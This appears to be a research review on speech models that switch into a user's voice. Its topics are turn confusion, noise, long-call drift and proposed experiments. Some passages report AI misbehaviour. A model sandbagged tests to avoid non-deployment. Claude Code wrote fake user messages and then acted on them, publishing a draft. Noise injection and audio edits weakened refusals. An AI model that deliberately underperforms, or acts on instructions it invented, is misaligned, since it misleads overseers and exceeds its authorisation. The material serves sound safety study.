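OpenAI linked some voice switches to short, often inaudible messages, which also fits the explanation that the model loses track of whose turn it is. A cough contains very little of the user's voice, so it gives the model almost nothing new to copy, although earlier turns remain in the context. But it leaves the user's turn looking unfinished, and an unfinished turn is most likely to continue with more speech from the user. The link is weaker evidence against a breakdown than against copying, because a nearly silent message is unusual input and might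 disrupt the model in other ways.

### One stream or two

It is easiest to imagine a model losing track of whose turn it is in a single-stream design, where both speakers' tokens share one sequence. Speech synthesisers that read out two-person scripts face a similar problem. *ZipVoice-Dialog* (2025) describes a system that adds one of two learned vectors to each piece of text, depending on who is speaking. The vectors start out random and identify the speaker without describing the voice. With the wrong vector, such a system would presumably produce fluent speech in the wrong voice, much like an assistant that had lost track of whose turn it was.

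OpenAI describes GPT-4o as one autoregressive model that handles all inputs and outputs, but does not explain in the system card how the model arranges the two speakers' audio. GPT-4o may therefore be better protected against losing track of turns than a model that uses a simple single stream.

In Moshi, each speaker's tokens always occupy the same places in a frame, so the model has no turn marker to misread. It can still misjudge when to speak, but that should make it interrupt or stay silent, not change its voice. It would use the user's voice only if it put speech that belongs on the user's channel on its own channel. If lost turns cause most voice switches, two-stream models should have far fewer switches than single-stream models. If displacement causes most of them, the difference should be smaller, because the user's audio is still in the context. If the 1.3% of segments that failed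 Kyutai's test of Moshi were real switches, they would be hard to explain by lost turns.

Two-stream models suffer general breakdowns. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four full-duplex models. In three, the voice moved away from its starting point as the speech deteriorated. In the fourth, replies became slow or stopped, while the voice stayed fairly stable. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) links gibberish in Moshi and PersonaPlex to losing the first entry in the model's stored context, a cause that does not involve the user's voice. General breakdown is therefore a good candidate explanation for voice drift, but a weaker one for switches to the user's voice, because the first study compared each model's voice only with its own first minute,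 not with the user's voice.

### The user's voice inside the model

A model can copy the user through displacement or a lost turn only if information about the user's voice reaches the part of the network that predicts speech. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this information is retained by two full-duplex models, Moshi and their own modified version of SALM-Duplex. They fed the models recordings of people reading aloud and collected the hidden states, the numbers that each layer of the network computes. They then trained a separate network to judge, from hidden states alone, whether two recordings came from the same person.

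Their main measure is the equal error rate. A verifier can wrongly match two different people or wrongly reject two recordings of the same person, and a stricter threshold makes false matches rarer but false rejections more common. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common. It is 50% for guessing and 0% for perfect identification.

| Model and its input | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers | All layers, user's voice anonymised |
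|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, audio tokens | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 36.9% |
| SALM-Duplex, audio tokens | 7.5% | 14.0% | 20.1% | 11.2% | 41.0% |
| SALM-Duplex, speech-recognition encoder | 24.6% | 28.6% | 32.1% | 28.5% | 34.6% |

Moshi's last layer identifies the user about as well as its first layer does. One likely reason is that Moshi is also trained to predict the user's audio, which requires information about the user's voice. In SALM-Duplex, information about the user's identity fades in later layers, which Kuzmin and colleagues attribute to a gradual shift away from speaker features.

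How much of the speaker's identity a model retains depends heavily on the type of encoder. The version of SALM-Duplex with a speech-recognition encoder retained much less than the version with audio tokens, and its answers were closer in meaning to the reference answers. Using such an encoder looks like an easy way to give the model less of the user's voice to copy. However, the researchers scored only the text of the answers, so any loss of tone or emotion would not have affected the scores.

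They also tried replacing the user's voice before the audio reached the model. For Moshi, this raised the equal error rate from 6.4% to 36.9%, but successful turn-taking fell from 85% to 72%, and answers moved further from the references. Processing slowed from 17 times real time to 1.6 times, which is still fast enough for conversation. The protection also weakened over ten turns of conversation, with Moshi's score falling from 0.83 to 0.67 on a privacy scale where 1 means the verifier cannot link the speaker's recordings.

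Anonymising the input would probably not prevent voice switches, but the model could then copy only a substitute for the user's real voice. The switch might still startle the user, but there would be less risk of the assistant impersonating them.

Kuzmin and colleagues did not measure the voice of the replies, and a model can have information about the user's voice without using it in its own speech. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) warns that speaker information left in a representation can leak into generated speech, but also that the speaker information a classifier can detect is not the same as the similarity people hear between voices. No published study appears to measure directly whether the timbre of a model's replies moves towards the user's, though Kyutai's test of Moshi comes closest.

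### Text models that confuse who said what

Text models make similar mistakes, and their words are easier to check than a voice. In a chat, special markers separate the turns and determine whose words the model writes. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give a model a question, an answer and the marker for a new user turn, then let it continue. If the model writes a relevant follow-up, that is evidence that it has learned how users respond, even if nobody trained it specifically to write their side.

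Assistants sometimes write the user's turn themselves. On the forum LessWrong, Young reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote itself messages beginning with "Human:" while monitoring training runs, and then acted on them. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Claude for the five worst errors in a draft. Claude listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, Claude replied that he had given the instruction. Dwyer (2026) argues in *Claude mixes up who said what* that this is a different fault from hallucination.

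These cases closely match the lost-turn explanation, since the model fluently writes what the user might say instead of replying. One commenter on Young's post suspects that the turn markers had failed, and notes that pretrained models often continue the user's side of a chat that has no markers. Some cases occurred when the model might have expected a user message but had none, such as between automated checks or after a notice that a background task had finished. The nearly empty voice messages that OpenAI describes leave a similar gap. But these cases are anecdotes, and nobody appears to have published how often this failure happens.

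*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) measured the rate of a related failure in pairs of AI agents negotiating hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. A conversation counted as echoing if an agent abandoned its role and began to talk like its partner, for example if a customer's agent started to speak for the hotel. Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the type of negotiation. It averaged 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for the others. GPT-4o identified the cases and agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations.

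Echoing resembles displacement more than a lost turn, because the agent still speaks in its own turn but its partner's words seem to outweigh its assigned role. It typically appeared after seven or more turns. Explicitly telling the agent to represent only the customer reduced echoing but did not end it. Requiring structured responses cut it to 9%.

The comparison with voices has a weakness. Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasise business roles. If so, a customer agent that talks like a seller may be returning to a habit from training rather than copying its partner. A voice assistant is trained to use its approved voice, so the same tendency would make it less likely to copy the user.

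Some adaptation to a conversation partner is also normal. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that text models adapt their wording to a dialogue, and that how they adapt depends on which speaker they replace. A small shift towards the user's way of speaking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has confused the speakers.

### An experiment to tell them apart

A researcher could test the explanations by varying the voice prompt, the noise and the turn markers separately, and measuring how similar each reply is to the approved voice and to the user's. PersonaPlex would be a suitable two-stream model because its weights are public and it takes its voice from a sample. The researcher would also need a single-stream model with a voice prompt, in which they could delay or omit the marker that ends the user's turn. With PersonaPlex, which has no such marker, they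 would cut the user's message short instead.

If displacement is the cause, shortening the voice prompt from ten seconds to three should increase copying, even when the turns are clear. If lost turns are the cause, prompt length should matter little, and disturbing the turn boundaries should increase copying even when the audio is clean. Noise could matter under all three explanations. Adding noise without moving the turn boundaries would show whether it affects copying directly or mainly by cutting turns short.

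Measuring a reply's similarity to both the approved voice and the user's voice would help show whether the model is copying the user or its voice is breaking down. Suppose similarity to the approved voice falls from 0.70 to 0.30. If similarity to the user rises from 0.10 to 0.60, the model is copying the user, but if it stays near 0.10, the voice has only deteriorated. The researcher could also repeat the conversation with another person speaking the user's lines. If the wrong voice comes from the user's audio, it should change with the speaker.

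To separate displacement from a lost turn, people who did not know the test condition could read the transcripts and judge whether the words belonged to the assistant or the user. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026) scores voices by the share of speech whose detected speaker matches the speaker named in the script. Researchers could use the same score for an assistant, which has no script, because they know who should be speaking.

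Average similarity to the user's voice would not be enough to distinguish these explanations. The average could rise by 0.01 because every reply rose by 0.01, which would suggest mild displacement, or because 2% of replies rose by 0.5, as one would expect from lost turns. The researcher would need to examine the whole distribution, with enough replies to catch rare switches.

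## Whether noise and other ordinary changes of input release what was suppressed

Background noise can weaken the restraint on a suppressed ability, which makes the unwanted behaviour more common, or weaken the ability itself, which makes the behaviour rarer or less convincing. Let r be the probability that the restraint fails, and c the probability that the model then produces the behaviour. A user encounters the behaviour with probability rc. The invented figures below show how the two effects can combine.

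| Noise | Restraint fails (r) | Ability still works (c) | Behaviour appears (rc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Moderate | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| Severe | 50% | 2% | 1% |

The behaviour is most common at moderate noise, so testing only with silence and severe noise would miss the worst case. A tester who saw the rate fall from 3.5% to 1% might also conclude that the restraint had recovered, when it had become ten times more likely to fail.

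### What a noisy voice prompt does to the copy

Speech synthesis research mostly provides evidence about the ability to clone voices, because its systems are supposed to copy the voice they hear. In *Towards Real-world Environment-aware Zero-shot Text-to-speech Synthesis*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the text-to-speech model F5-TTS on clean read speech, then gave it voice prompts with and without added noise and simulated room echo. The noise ranged from 20 decibels below the speech, a hundredth of its power, to the same level as the speech.

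They also tested two versions of their own system, which separates the speaker's voice from the background before copying it. One version removes only noise, and the other also removes echo. Listeners rated how much each copy sounded like the speaker, and were told to ignore the background.

| System | Speaker similarity, clean → degraded prompt | Word error rate, clean → degraded | Listeners' rating of likeness, clean → degraded |
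|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 0.590 → 0.317 | 2.30% → 2.80% | 3.46 → 3.19 |
| Noise separated | 0.617 → 0.380 | 2.07% → 2.75% | 3.49 → 3.30 |
| Noise and echo separated | 0.628 → 0.486 | 2.03% → 2.24% | 3.48 → 3.37 |

F5-TTS lost nearly half its speaker similarity, while its word error rate rose by only half a percentage point. Noise can therefore change the copied voice a lot before the words become hard to follow. Someone who checked only transcripts, as OpenAI did in most of its audio tests of GPT-4o, would see almost no change.

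The listeners heard a smaller difference than the similarity scores suggest. Systems like F5-TTS tend to reproduce the noise in the prompt along with the voice, and that noise can lower the similarity score even when the voice is right. Real recordings of the speakers scored only 3.52 and 3.43 in the two listening tests, so the copies made from degraded prompts were still fairly close.

Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, similarly found that the choice of voice prompt affected how closely the model matched the speaker's voice more than how accurately it spoke the words. They tested Qwen3-TTS, another text-to-speech model, with several voice prompts for each speaker, some with added noise. A rule that picked the prompt with the best predicted sound quality chose a clean one 79% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Compared with choosing at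 random, the rule raised speaker similarity by 0.113 but lowered the word error rate by only 0.21 percentage points.

A small network trained to find prompts that produce intelligible speech lowered the word error rate by 0.63 points, even though it chose a clean prompt only 31% of the time. Intelligibility evidently depends on properties of the prompt other than how clean it is. For example, in the models that also take the prompt's transcript as input, prompts that ended in silence tended to give clearer speech.

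Even without added noise, the choice of prompt affects how closely a model copies a voice. When Turetzky and Adi cut several three-second prompts from the same recording, using the best ones instead of random ones raised F5-TTS's speaker similarity by about 0.10. The prompts that gave the closest copies were largely the same across the four models they tested, so a prompt that works badly in one model is likely to work badly in others.

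Newer systems copy voices from noisy recordings quite well. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a test on 894 cases with real voice prompts that were noisy, full of echo or otherwise unclear. Speaker similarity was 0.76 on the noisy prompts and 0.74 on those with echo, compared with 0.82 in English and 0.85 in Chinese on an ordinary benchmark scored with the same verification network. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ and the degraded recordings have no clean versions, but it suggests that a bad phone line would not reliably stop a current model from copying the caller.

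Cleaning up a recording can also remove some of the voice. In the same tests, switching on noise removal in MiniMax's commercial system improved the sound but lowered speaker similarity from 0.67 to 0.64 on noisy prompts, and from 0.62 to 0.57 on prompts with echo. *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026) found the same trade-off in two other models, although noise removal slightly raised speaker similarity in ElevenLabs' system on prompts with echo. This loss is a drawback for a cloning service, but it would be a small benefit for an assistant that cleans up its users' audio, since the model would receive a little less of the voice it should not copy.

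### Which of the two voices the noise covers

An assistant usually gets its approved voice from training or a clean studio recording, while the noise comes in with the user's speech. If noise mainly makes a voice harder to copy, it should make the assistant less likely to copy the user's voice without affecting the approved one.

*Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) tests a system that repeats what a speaker said in one recording with the emotion of another. Adding noise to the first recording at 10 decibels below the speech raised the word error rate from 3.65% to 7.74%, but hardly affected the emotion, which the system took from the clean second recording. The similarity to that emotion fell only from 0.67 to 0.64.

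That system doesn't have to determine which recording supplies the words and which supplies the emotion. An assistant has to keep track of who is speaking throughout a conversation, and noise can interfere by hiding where the user's turn ends. So noise might still cause a voice switch, even though it makes the user's voice harder to copy.

The advantage reverses if the approved voice is the noisy one. If a company records PersonaPlex's voice prompt in a busy office and a customer calls with a good headset, the customer's voice is the clearer of the two in the model's context. This harmless change directly weakens the restraint, but the synthesis studies cannot show whether it leads to imitation, because no user speaks to the systems they tested.

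### Adding noise to a model's weights

The best-known evidence that noise can release a suppressed ability comes from text models, where the noise is a random change to the model's weights, not sound. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. In most of their experiments, they told a model in its prompt to answer questions incorrectly. They then added a random number to each of its weights and checked whether its score improved.

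They drew the random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which they raised from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Beyond 0.01 the models became incoherent. They repeated this with five sets of random numbers and calculated the improvement ratio

φ = m/b,

where b is the model's score without noise and m is its best score at any noise level. A ratio of 1.5 means that the best noisy version scored 50% higher than the original.

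The models ranged from small ones in Microsoft's Phi-3 family to Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and test | How the model came to underperform | φ when trying normally | φ when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.05 | 2.48 |
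| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Training | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

In every combination of model and test, the underperforming version gained more from noise than the normal one. But the effect varied widely, and a single set of random numbers was not always enough to show it. In Llama-3-8B, the least reliable case, only 61% of individual trials exceeded the normal model's highest ratio.

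The ratios also overstate the typical effect of noise, because each one uses the best of about 500 noisy versions of a model. They show that some random changes release the ability, but they are little evidence of how often that happens.

On multiple-choice tests, noise could also raise a low score just by scrambling the model's answers. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means that it scored below 10% without noise, since no score can exceed 100%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so scrambling alone could more than double its score.

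Scrambling cannot explain all the results. In three models that Tice and colleagues tested with up to 100 sets of random numbers, the best score rose until it levelled off near the model's normal performance. The mathematics problems are also open-ended, so a random answer is almost always wrong.

The DeepSeek model is closer to an assistant with a trained restraint, because its developers had trained it to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, noise raised its score fivefold, but the standard error of that ratio was 1.67, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

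Mistral Large had instructions to do its best on 30 problems, but it came across a note from the developer saying that it would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold. Without noise, it solved 66.6% of the problems and sometimes wrote that it would give a wrong answer to stay below the threshold. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30 and did not mention the note.

Noise seems to have stopped these versions from acting on the note without damaging their arithmetic, because the reason to underperform was in the context and the mathematical skill was in the weights. It is harder to disrupt one without the other in an assistant with a voice prompt, because damaging the model's ability to copy voices would also make it worse at keeping to the approved voice.

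Adding noise to a model's weights is also a poor test of how microphone noise would affect it. Weight noise alters every calculation the model makes, whatever the input, and ordinary training does not prepare a model for it. Microphone noise changes only the audio input, and speech models such as Moshi train on noisy recordings. The experiments by Tice and colleagues are good evidence that a restraint can be more fragile than the ability it suppresses, but they cannot show that traffic noise would disable the restraint.

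### Adding noise to a model's activations

Adding noise to a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, is one step closer to microphone noise, because a noisy input changes them too. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz found that this weakens language models' safety guardrails (*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, 2025). In *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues measured both the loss of refusals and the loss of general ability, so the two effects can be compared.

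They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding random noise in proportion to the normal spread of its activations. They measured ability by the average score on 11 standard tests, and safety by sending harmful requests and counting the replies that did not open with a refusal. Two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and one from the HarmBench safety benchmark, also judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Activation noise | Ability score | No refusal at the start | Harmful, according to HarmBench | Harmful, according to Llama Guard |
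|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 13.3% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 8% of normal spread | 60.6% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 19.3% |
| 10% of normal spread | 56.9% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 37.3% |
| Strongest tested | 51.8% | 56.0% | 23.3% | 62.7% |

With 8% noise, the share of harmful replies roughly doubled, as measured by both classifiers, while the ability score fell by only about a tenth. Noise therefore initially weakened restraint more than ability.

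With the strongest noise, the model skipped the refusal much more often, but the HarmBench classifier found slightly fewer harmful replies than at 10%. This would happen if the model had become less able to produce a harmful answer even when it did not refuse. But Llama Guard's figure kept rising. Both classifiers were scoring increasingly damaged text and may have handled it differently, so it is uncertain whether harmful answers peaked.

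Adding noise to this model's weights had a similar effect. At the highest noise level Liu and colleagues tested, the model's ability score fell to 59.9% and HarmBench rated 16.7% of its replies harmful.

Another 100 steps of safety training reduced the rate of harmful replies on HarmBench with 10% activation noise from 25.7% to 21.1%. A short final stage, which trained the model to withstand small random changes to its weights, lowered the rate to 19.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary safety training, which also reduced the rate without noise from 10.7% to 6.7%. In the earlier log-odds illustration, this training corresponds to widening the margin.

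Street noise probably does less harm than activation noise that lowers a model's ability by the same amount. Traffic noise has regular patterns, so a model trained on it can learn to filter it out in its early layers. Activation noise consists of fresh random numbers inserted inside the network, which the model cannot filter out this way.

### From text to speech, and from one speaker to another

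Switching from written to spoken requests changes a model's input far more than traffic noise does, but it had little effect on GPT-4o's refusals. In the safety tests that OpenAI ran in both forms, 5% of the model's replies to written requests were unsafe, compared with 7% for spoken ones. The model wrongly refused 19% of harmless requests in text and 18% in speech.

The unsafe share rose from 5% to 7%. OpenAI does not give the number of test questions, but if there were 300 in each format, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The spoken questions were clean synthetic speech, so the test shows that refusals carried over to speech but does not measure whether they withstand noise.

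GPT-4o's refusals did not depend on the user's voice either, and a change of speaker or accent had little effect on its abilities. Its scores on knowledge and common-sense questions were slightly lower with a varied set of human voices than with OpenAI's preset voices, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Carrying over refusals from text helps only if the text model had relevant requests to refuse. OpenAI also wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, a request that cannot arise in writing. An early version refused in 83% of the cases where it should have. After training on this specifically, the released version refused in 98%. Voice copying is similar, because written conversations cannot train a model to keep to one voice.

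Consistent behaviour across voices can also mean that a model barely distinguishes between speakers. *Still Between Us?* (2026) tested how spoken language models handle another person interrupting the user. The models largely treated all the speech as coming from one person, and their replies changed little when the voice did. This is harmless when the model has to refuse a request no matter who makes it, but it is a fault when a passer-by says something meant for someone else.

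Training on more conversations with several speakers did not by itself make the models use the sound of the voice.

How much sound itself affects refusals depends heavily on the model. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-AudioBench* that everyday audio edits raised the rate of harmful answers by more than 20 percentage points in some open models, but by less than two in GPT-4o's audio model.

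### Measuring both effects in one voice model

So far, the clearest evidence of suppressed behaviour being released comes from random changes inside a model. Changing the medium or the speaker barely affected GPT-4o's refusals, and noisy recordings mostly made voice copies worse. But refusing requests is a different restraint from limiting which voices a model uses, and OpenAI linked some of GPT-4o's voice switches to short, often inaudible messages. To find out whether ordinary noise releases voice copying, researchers would have to measure the restraint and the ability in the same model.

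PersonaPlex makes this fairly easy because the same recording can serve as either the voice prompt or the user's turn. A researcher would first use a noisy recording of a person as the voice prompt and measure how closely the model can copy that person's voice. The researcher would then restore a clean, approved voice prompt, play the noisy recording as the user's turn, and count how often the model answers in the user's voice.

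Repeating both steps with clean audio and at several noise levels would show how each effect changes with noise. Noise is weakening the restraint if accidental copying becomes more common even as deliberate copying gets worse, but it is only lowering quality if both decline.

The researcher could use existing recordings from the benchmark introduced in *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026), which has 6,000 pairs of voice prompts and texts, including 1,000 with noisy prompts and 1,000 with prompts from spontaneous, real-world speech. To control the noise level, the researcher could add noise to the benchmark's clean recordings. The researcher would have to add short coughs and nearly silent messages separately, since there is no reason to include them in a benchmark for voice cloning.

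The study of long sessions by Kim and colleagues has a good scoring method for noise tests to follow. They recorded the model's audio on its own channel, so the user's speech could not contaminate the measurement. They cut the model's speech into three-second pieces and discarded any remainder shorter than two seconds. Their reference was the model's own first minute, which noise could also affect, so a noise test should instead use the approved voice prompt and a clean recording of the user as references.

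A researcher would need about 8,000 conversations at each noise level to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in voice switches from 0.1% to 0.3% of conversations. If the rates were ten times lower, the researcher would need almost 80,000 at each level.

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities could use a much smaller test to detect a weakening restraint before the model switched voices. The researcher would record the same reply in the approved voice and in the user's, convert both recordings to audio tokens, and calculate the probability the model assigns to each after clean and noisy questions. The first few frames would matter most, since a model that has begun in one voice tends to continue in it. If noise consistently narrowed the gap between the two probabilities, it would be weakening the restraint, even if the model still used the approved voice every time.

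The researcher should also run the test with the noise added to the approved voice prompt and the user's recording left clean. If noise affects voice copying mainly by making one voice clearer than the other, copying of the user's voice should increase most in this condition.

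## Whether long conversations wear the restraint down

A voice assistant may keep the same voice throughout a typical test but change it during a long call. The best evidence comes from an October 2026 study by Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University, who held 90 simulated conversations of up to ten minutes with each of four full-duplex models: Moshi, PersonaPlex, Raon-SpeechChat from the Korean games company Krafton, and MiniCPM-o 4.5 from the Chinese group OpenBMB.

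A language model wrote the simulated user's lines, and a speech synthesiser read them in the same voice every time. The user waited for the model being tested to finish speaking and stopped talking when interrupted. If the tested model stayed silent for three seconds, the user rephrased the last message, and after three such silences in a row the conversation ended. To track changes in the tested model's voice, the researchers compared each later minute of its speech with the first.

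| Model | Voice prompt | Context the model keeps | Similarity, second minute | Similarity, last measured minute | Conversations scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Yes | Last four minutes | 0.733 | 0.284 | 84 → 49 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | No | Everything | 0.816 | 0.234 | 89 → 12 |
| Moshi | No | Last four minutes | 0.682 | 0.560 | 67 → 11 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Yes | Everything | 0.775 | 0.734 | 87 → 27 |

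The last measured minute is the tenth for every model except Moshi, which said too little after the ninth.

The final scores are based on far fewer conversations than the early ones, because many conversations had ended or contained too little speech to score. 97% of Moshi's conversations and 67% of MiniCPM-o's ended before the ten-minute mark. The remaining conversations may not be typical, so part of the decline could come from which conversations were left to score. Moshi's score for the eighth minute, 0.590 from 43 conversations, is more reliable than its final one.

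### Losing the voice and losing the words

A low similarity score can come from garbled audio as well as from a change of voice. Late in the conversations, some models mumbled or produced sounds that were not speech, and these would match nobody's voice well. Kim and colleagues also compared the text each model generated for itself with a transcript of what it said. The word error rate between the two measures how far the speech had broken down.

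| Minute | PersonaPlex: similarity, word errors | Raon-SpeechChat: similarity, word errors | Moshi: similarity, word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.733, 5% | 0.816, 12% | 0.682, 2% |
| Fourth | 0.698, 7% | 0.806, 11% | 0.654, 2% |
| Sixth | 0.556, 12% | 0.794, 9% | 0.630, 2% |
| Eighth | 0.327, 24% | 0.688, 16% | 0.590, 2% |
| Ninth | 0.370, 33% | 0.569, 54% | 0.560, 6% |
| Tenth | 0.284, 98% | 0.234, 99% | Too little speech |

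Raon-SpeechChat seems to have simply broken down. Its voice barely changed for six minutes, then deteriorated along with its words. On a scale of 1 to 5, a language model rated the content of its replies 4.62 in the first minute and 1.03 in the last.

Moshi's voice drifted between the second and eighth minutes, with its similarity to the starting voice falling by 0.09. Its word error rate stayed near 2%, so garbled sound cannot explain the drift. The content of its replies did get worse, with the score falling from 4.77 to 3.74, and it sometimes repeated one phrase over and over.

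PersonaPlex falls between the two. By the sixth minute its voice had changed considerably, although most of its words were still correct. In the last minute nearly every word was wrong, so the scores from that minute are weak evidence of whose voice it was using.

MiniCPM-o 4.5 mostly kept its voice but stopped answering. In the tenth minute, it failed to respond in time on 76% of occasions.

### PersonaPlex loses its voice prompt

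The voice prompt that restrains PersonaPlex is at the beginning of its context, so the model discards it after about four minutes of conversation. The model's similarity score falls most steeply from then on.

Kim and colleagues tested a simple change, and the results support this explanation. They made PersonaPlex permanently keep its written and voice prompts and the first frame of dialogue, along with a moving window of roughly the last ten seconds. Without any training, this raised its similarity score in the last two minutes from 0.337 to 0.648, and lowered its word error rate from 44% to 6%. When they kept only the first four stored positions instead of the whole prompt, the similarity score was 0.488.

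The difference between 0.488 and 0.648 matters because the first few positions have a special role that has little to do with their content. In separate work, Kim and colleagues at KAIST played hour-long recordings of one side of a conversation to Moshi and PersonaPlex. Both models eventually produced gibberish in all 40 recordings. Keeping only the first stored entry prevented this in every test. In one PersonaPlex recording, that entry received more than 60% of the network's attention once the rest of the early context was gone. A model apparently needs more of the prompt to keep its voice than the single entry it needs to keep talking sensibly.

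The KAIST experiments also show that a model can break down without a user's voice to copy. Given only silence as input, the model still began producing gibberish after about 2.5 times the length of its context window, compared with 2.7 times for real conversation. But the researchers did not measure the model's voice.

Of the two models with a voice prompt, MiniCPM-o 4.5 kept the prompt in context for the whole conversation and held its voice, while PersonaPlex discarded the prompt and did not hold its voice. This fits the idea that a voice prompt works as long as the model can refer to it, but the two models differ in many other ways.

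### Two remedies

Kim and colleagues developed two remedies and applied them to every model except Moshi, which shares PersonaPlex's architecture. The first, self-distillation, relies on each model behaving well in short conversations. They had the original model hold conversations in segments of about two minutes, restarting it each time with a written summary of the conversation so far. Then they joined the segments into ten-minute conversations and trained a copy of the model to behave the same way without the restarts. The number of parameters they trained was only about 0.1% of the number in the main network.

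The second remedy combines this training with a compressed memory. The model keeps its prompt and the last ten seconds in full, and reduces each earlier second or so to one learned token. The table compares both remedies with the untrained version that keeps only the prompt and the last ten seconds. Each cell gives the similarity score for minutes 9–10, then the score for minutes 19–20 where available.

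| Model | Unmodified | Self-distillation | Self-distillation and compressed memory | Prompt and last ten seconds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.337 | 0.531 → 0.158 | 0.617 → 0.579 | 0.648 → 0.642 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.520 | 0.768 → 0.148 | 0.802 → 0.767 | 0.809 → 0.784 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.749 | 0.782 → 0.552 | 0.771 → 0.770 | 0.773 → 0.776 |

Self-distillation alone helped for the first ten minutes, the length covered in training, then failed badly. Adding the compressed memory kept the voice fairly steady for 20 minutes. But discarding the old context kept the voice at least as steady and needed no training.

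Old context therefore seems to cause much of the decline. In another test, the researchers hid the trained PersonaPlex's compressed memory, and its similarity score in minutes 9–10 rose from 0.617 to 0.683. However, the model can then no longer use what the user told it earlier. Even compressing old context loses a lot of information. MiniCPM-o 4.5 recalled a fact after ten minutes of silence in 87% of cases before the change and 46% after it.

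The modified models also show that a model can keep its voice even when its speech becomes inaccurate. With the compressed memory, Raon-SpeechChat got 44% of its words wrong in minutes 19–20, but its similarity score was still 0.767. Moshi showed the opposite pattern, so failing speech alone does not explain voice drift.

PersonaPlex drifted further with a less patient user. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues replaced the simulated user with OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, instructed to interrupt and make frequent short remarks such as "yeah". PersonaPlex's similarity score in the last two minutes was 0.224, compared with 0.337 for the calmer user. With the compressed memory, it was 0.599. The test had only 30 conversations per condition, but it suggests that the drift is not limited to unusually polite conversations.

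### Moshi's first minute

These results are compatible with Kyutai's finding that Moshi's voice was stable between 20 and 45 seconds. From the second minute to the eighth, Moshi's similarity score fell by about 0.015 per minute. At that rate, it would fall by about 0.006 in 25 seconds, too little to notice. Kyutai's test would also miss any drift that left Moshi's voice closer to its own reference than to the other speaker's.

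The new study uses the whole first minute as its reference, so it cannot detect changes within that minute. Together, the two tests suggest that Moshi's voice is steady at first and drifts slowly over several minutes. Kyutai's conclusion that the voice does not drift holds for the period it tested, but not for a conversation of ordinary length.

### Instructions that fade in text

Li, Liu and colleagues noticed a similar problem in text models two years earlier, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They made two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. One copy might have to reply in French while the other had to sound very happy. After each round, the researchers asked one copy a test question and used a short program to score whether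 the answer followed its instruction.

In 200 conversations with Llama 2, a model from 2023, the chatbot followed its own instruction less and less within eight rounds. It also gradually took on its partner's. This second result is the text equivalent of an assistant starting to sound like the user, a comparison the voice study did not make.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to its prompt. When a transformer generates a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The prompt's share is

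π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ,

where α₁ to αₙ are the weights on the prompt's n tokens. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000, and the share would shrink with every new token. In the attention head they plotted, the share instead stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote its own reply, then dropped sharply between turns. The partner's words seem to dilute the prompt more than the chatbot's own words do.

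To counteract this, Li and colleagues raised the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The chatbot then followed its instruction for longer but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. The result shows that more attention to the prompt helps, but not that a loss of attention caused the fading. Li and colleagues describe the link as a co-occurrence, and they measured attention in a much smaller version of Llama 2 than the one whose instructions faded.

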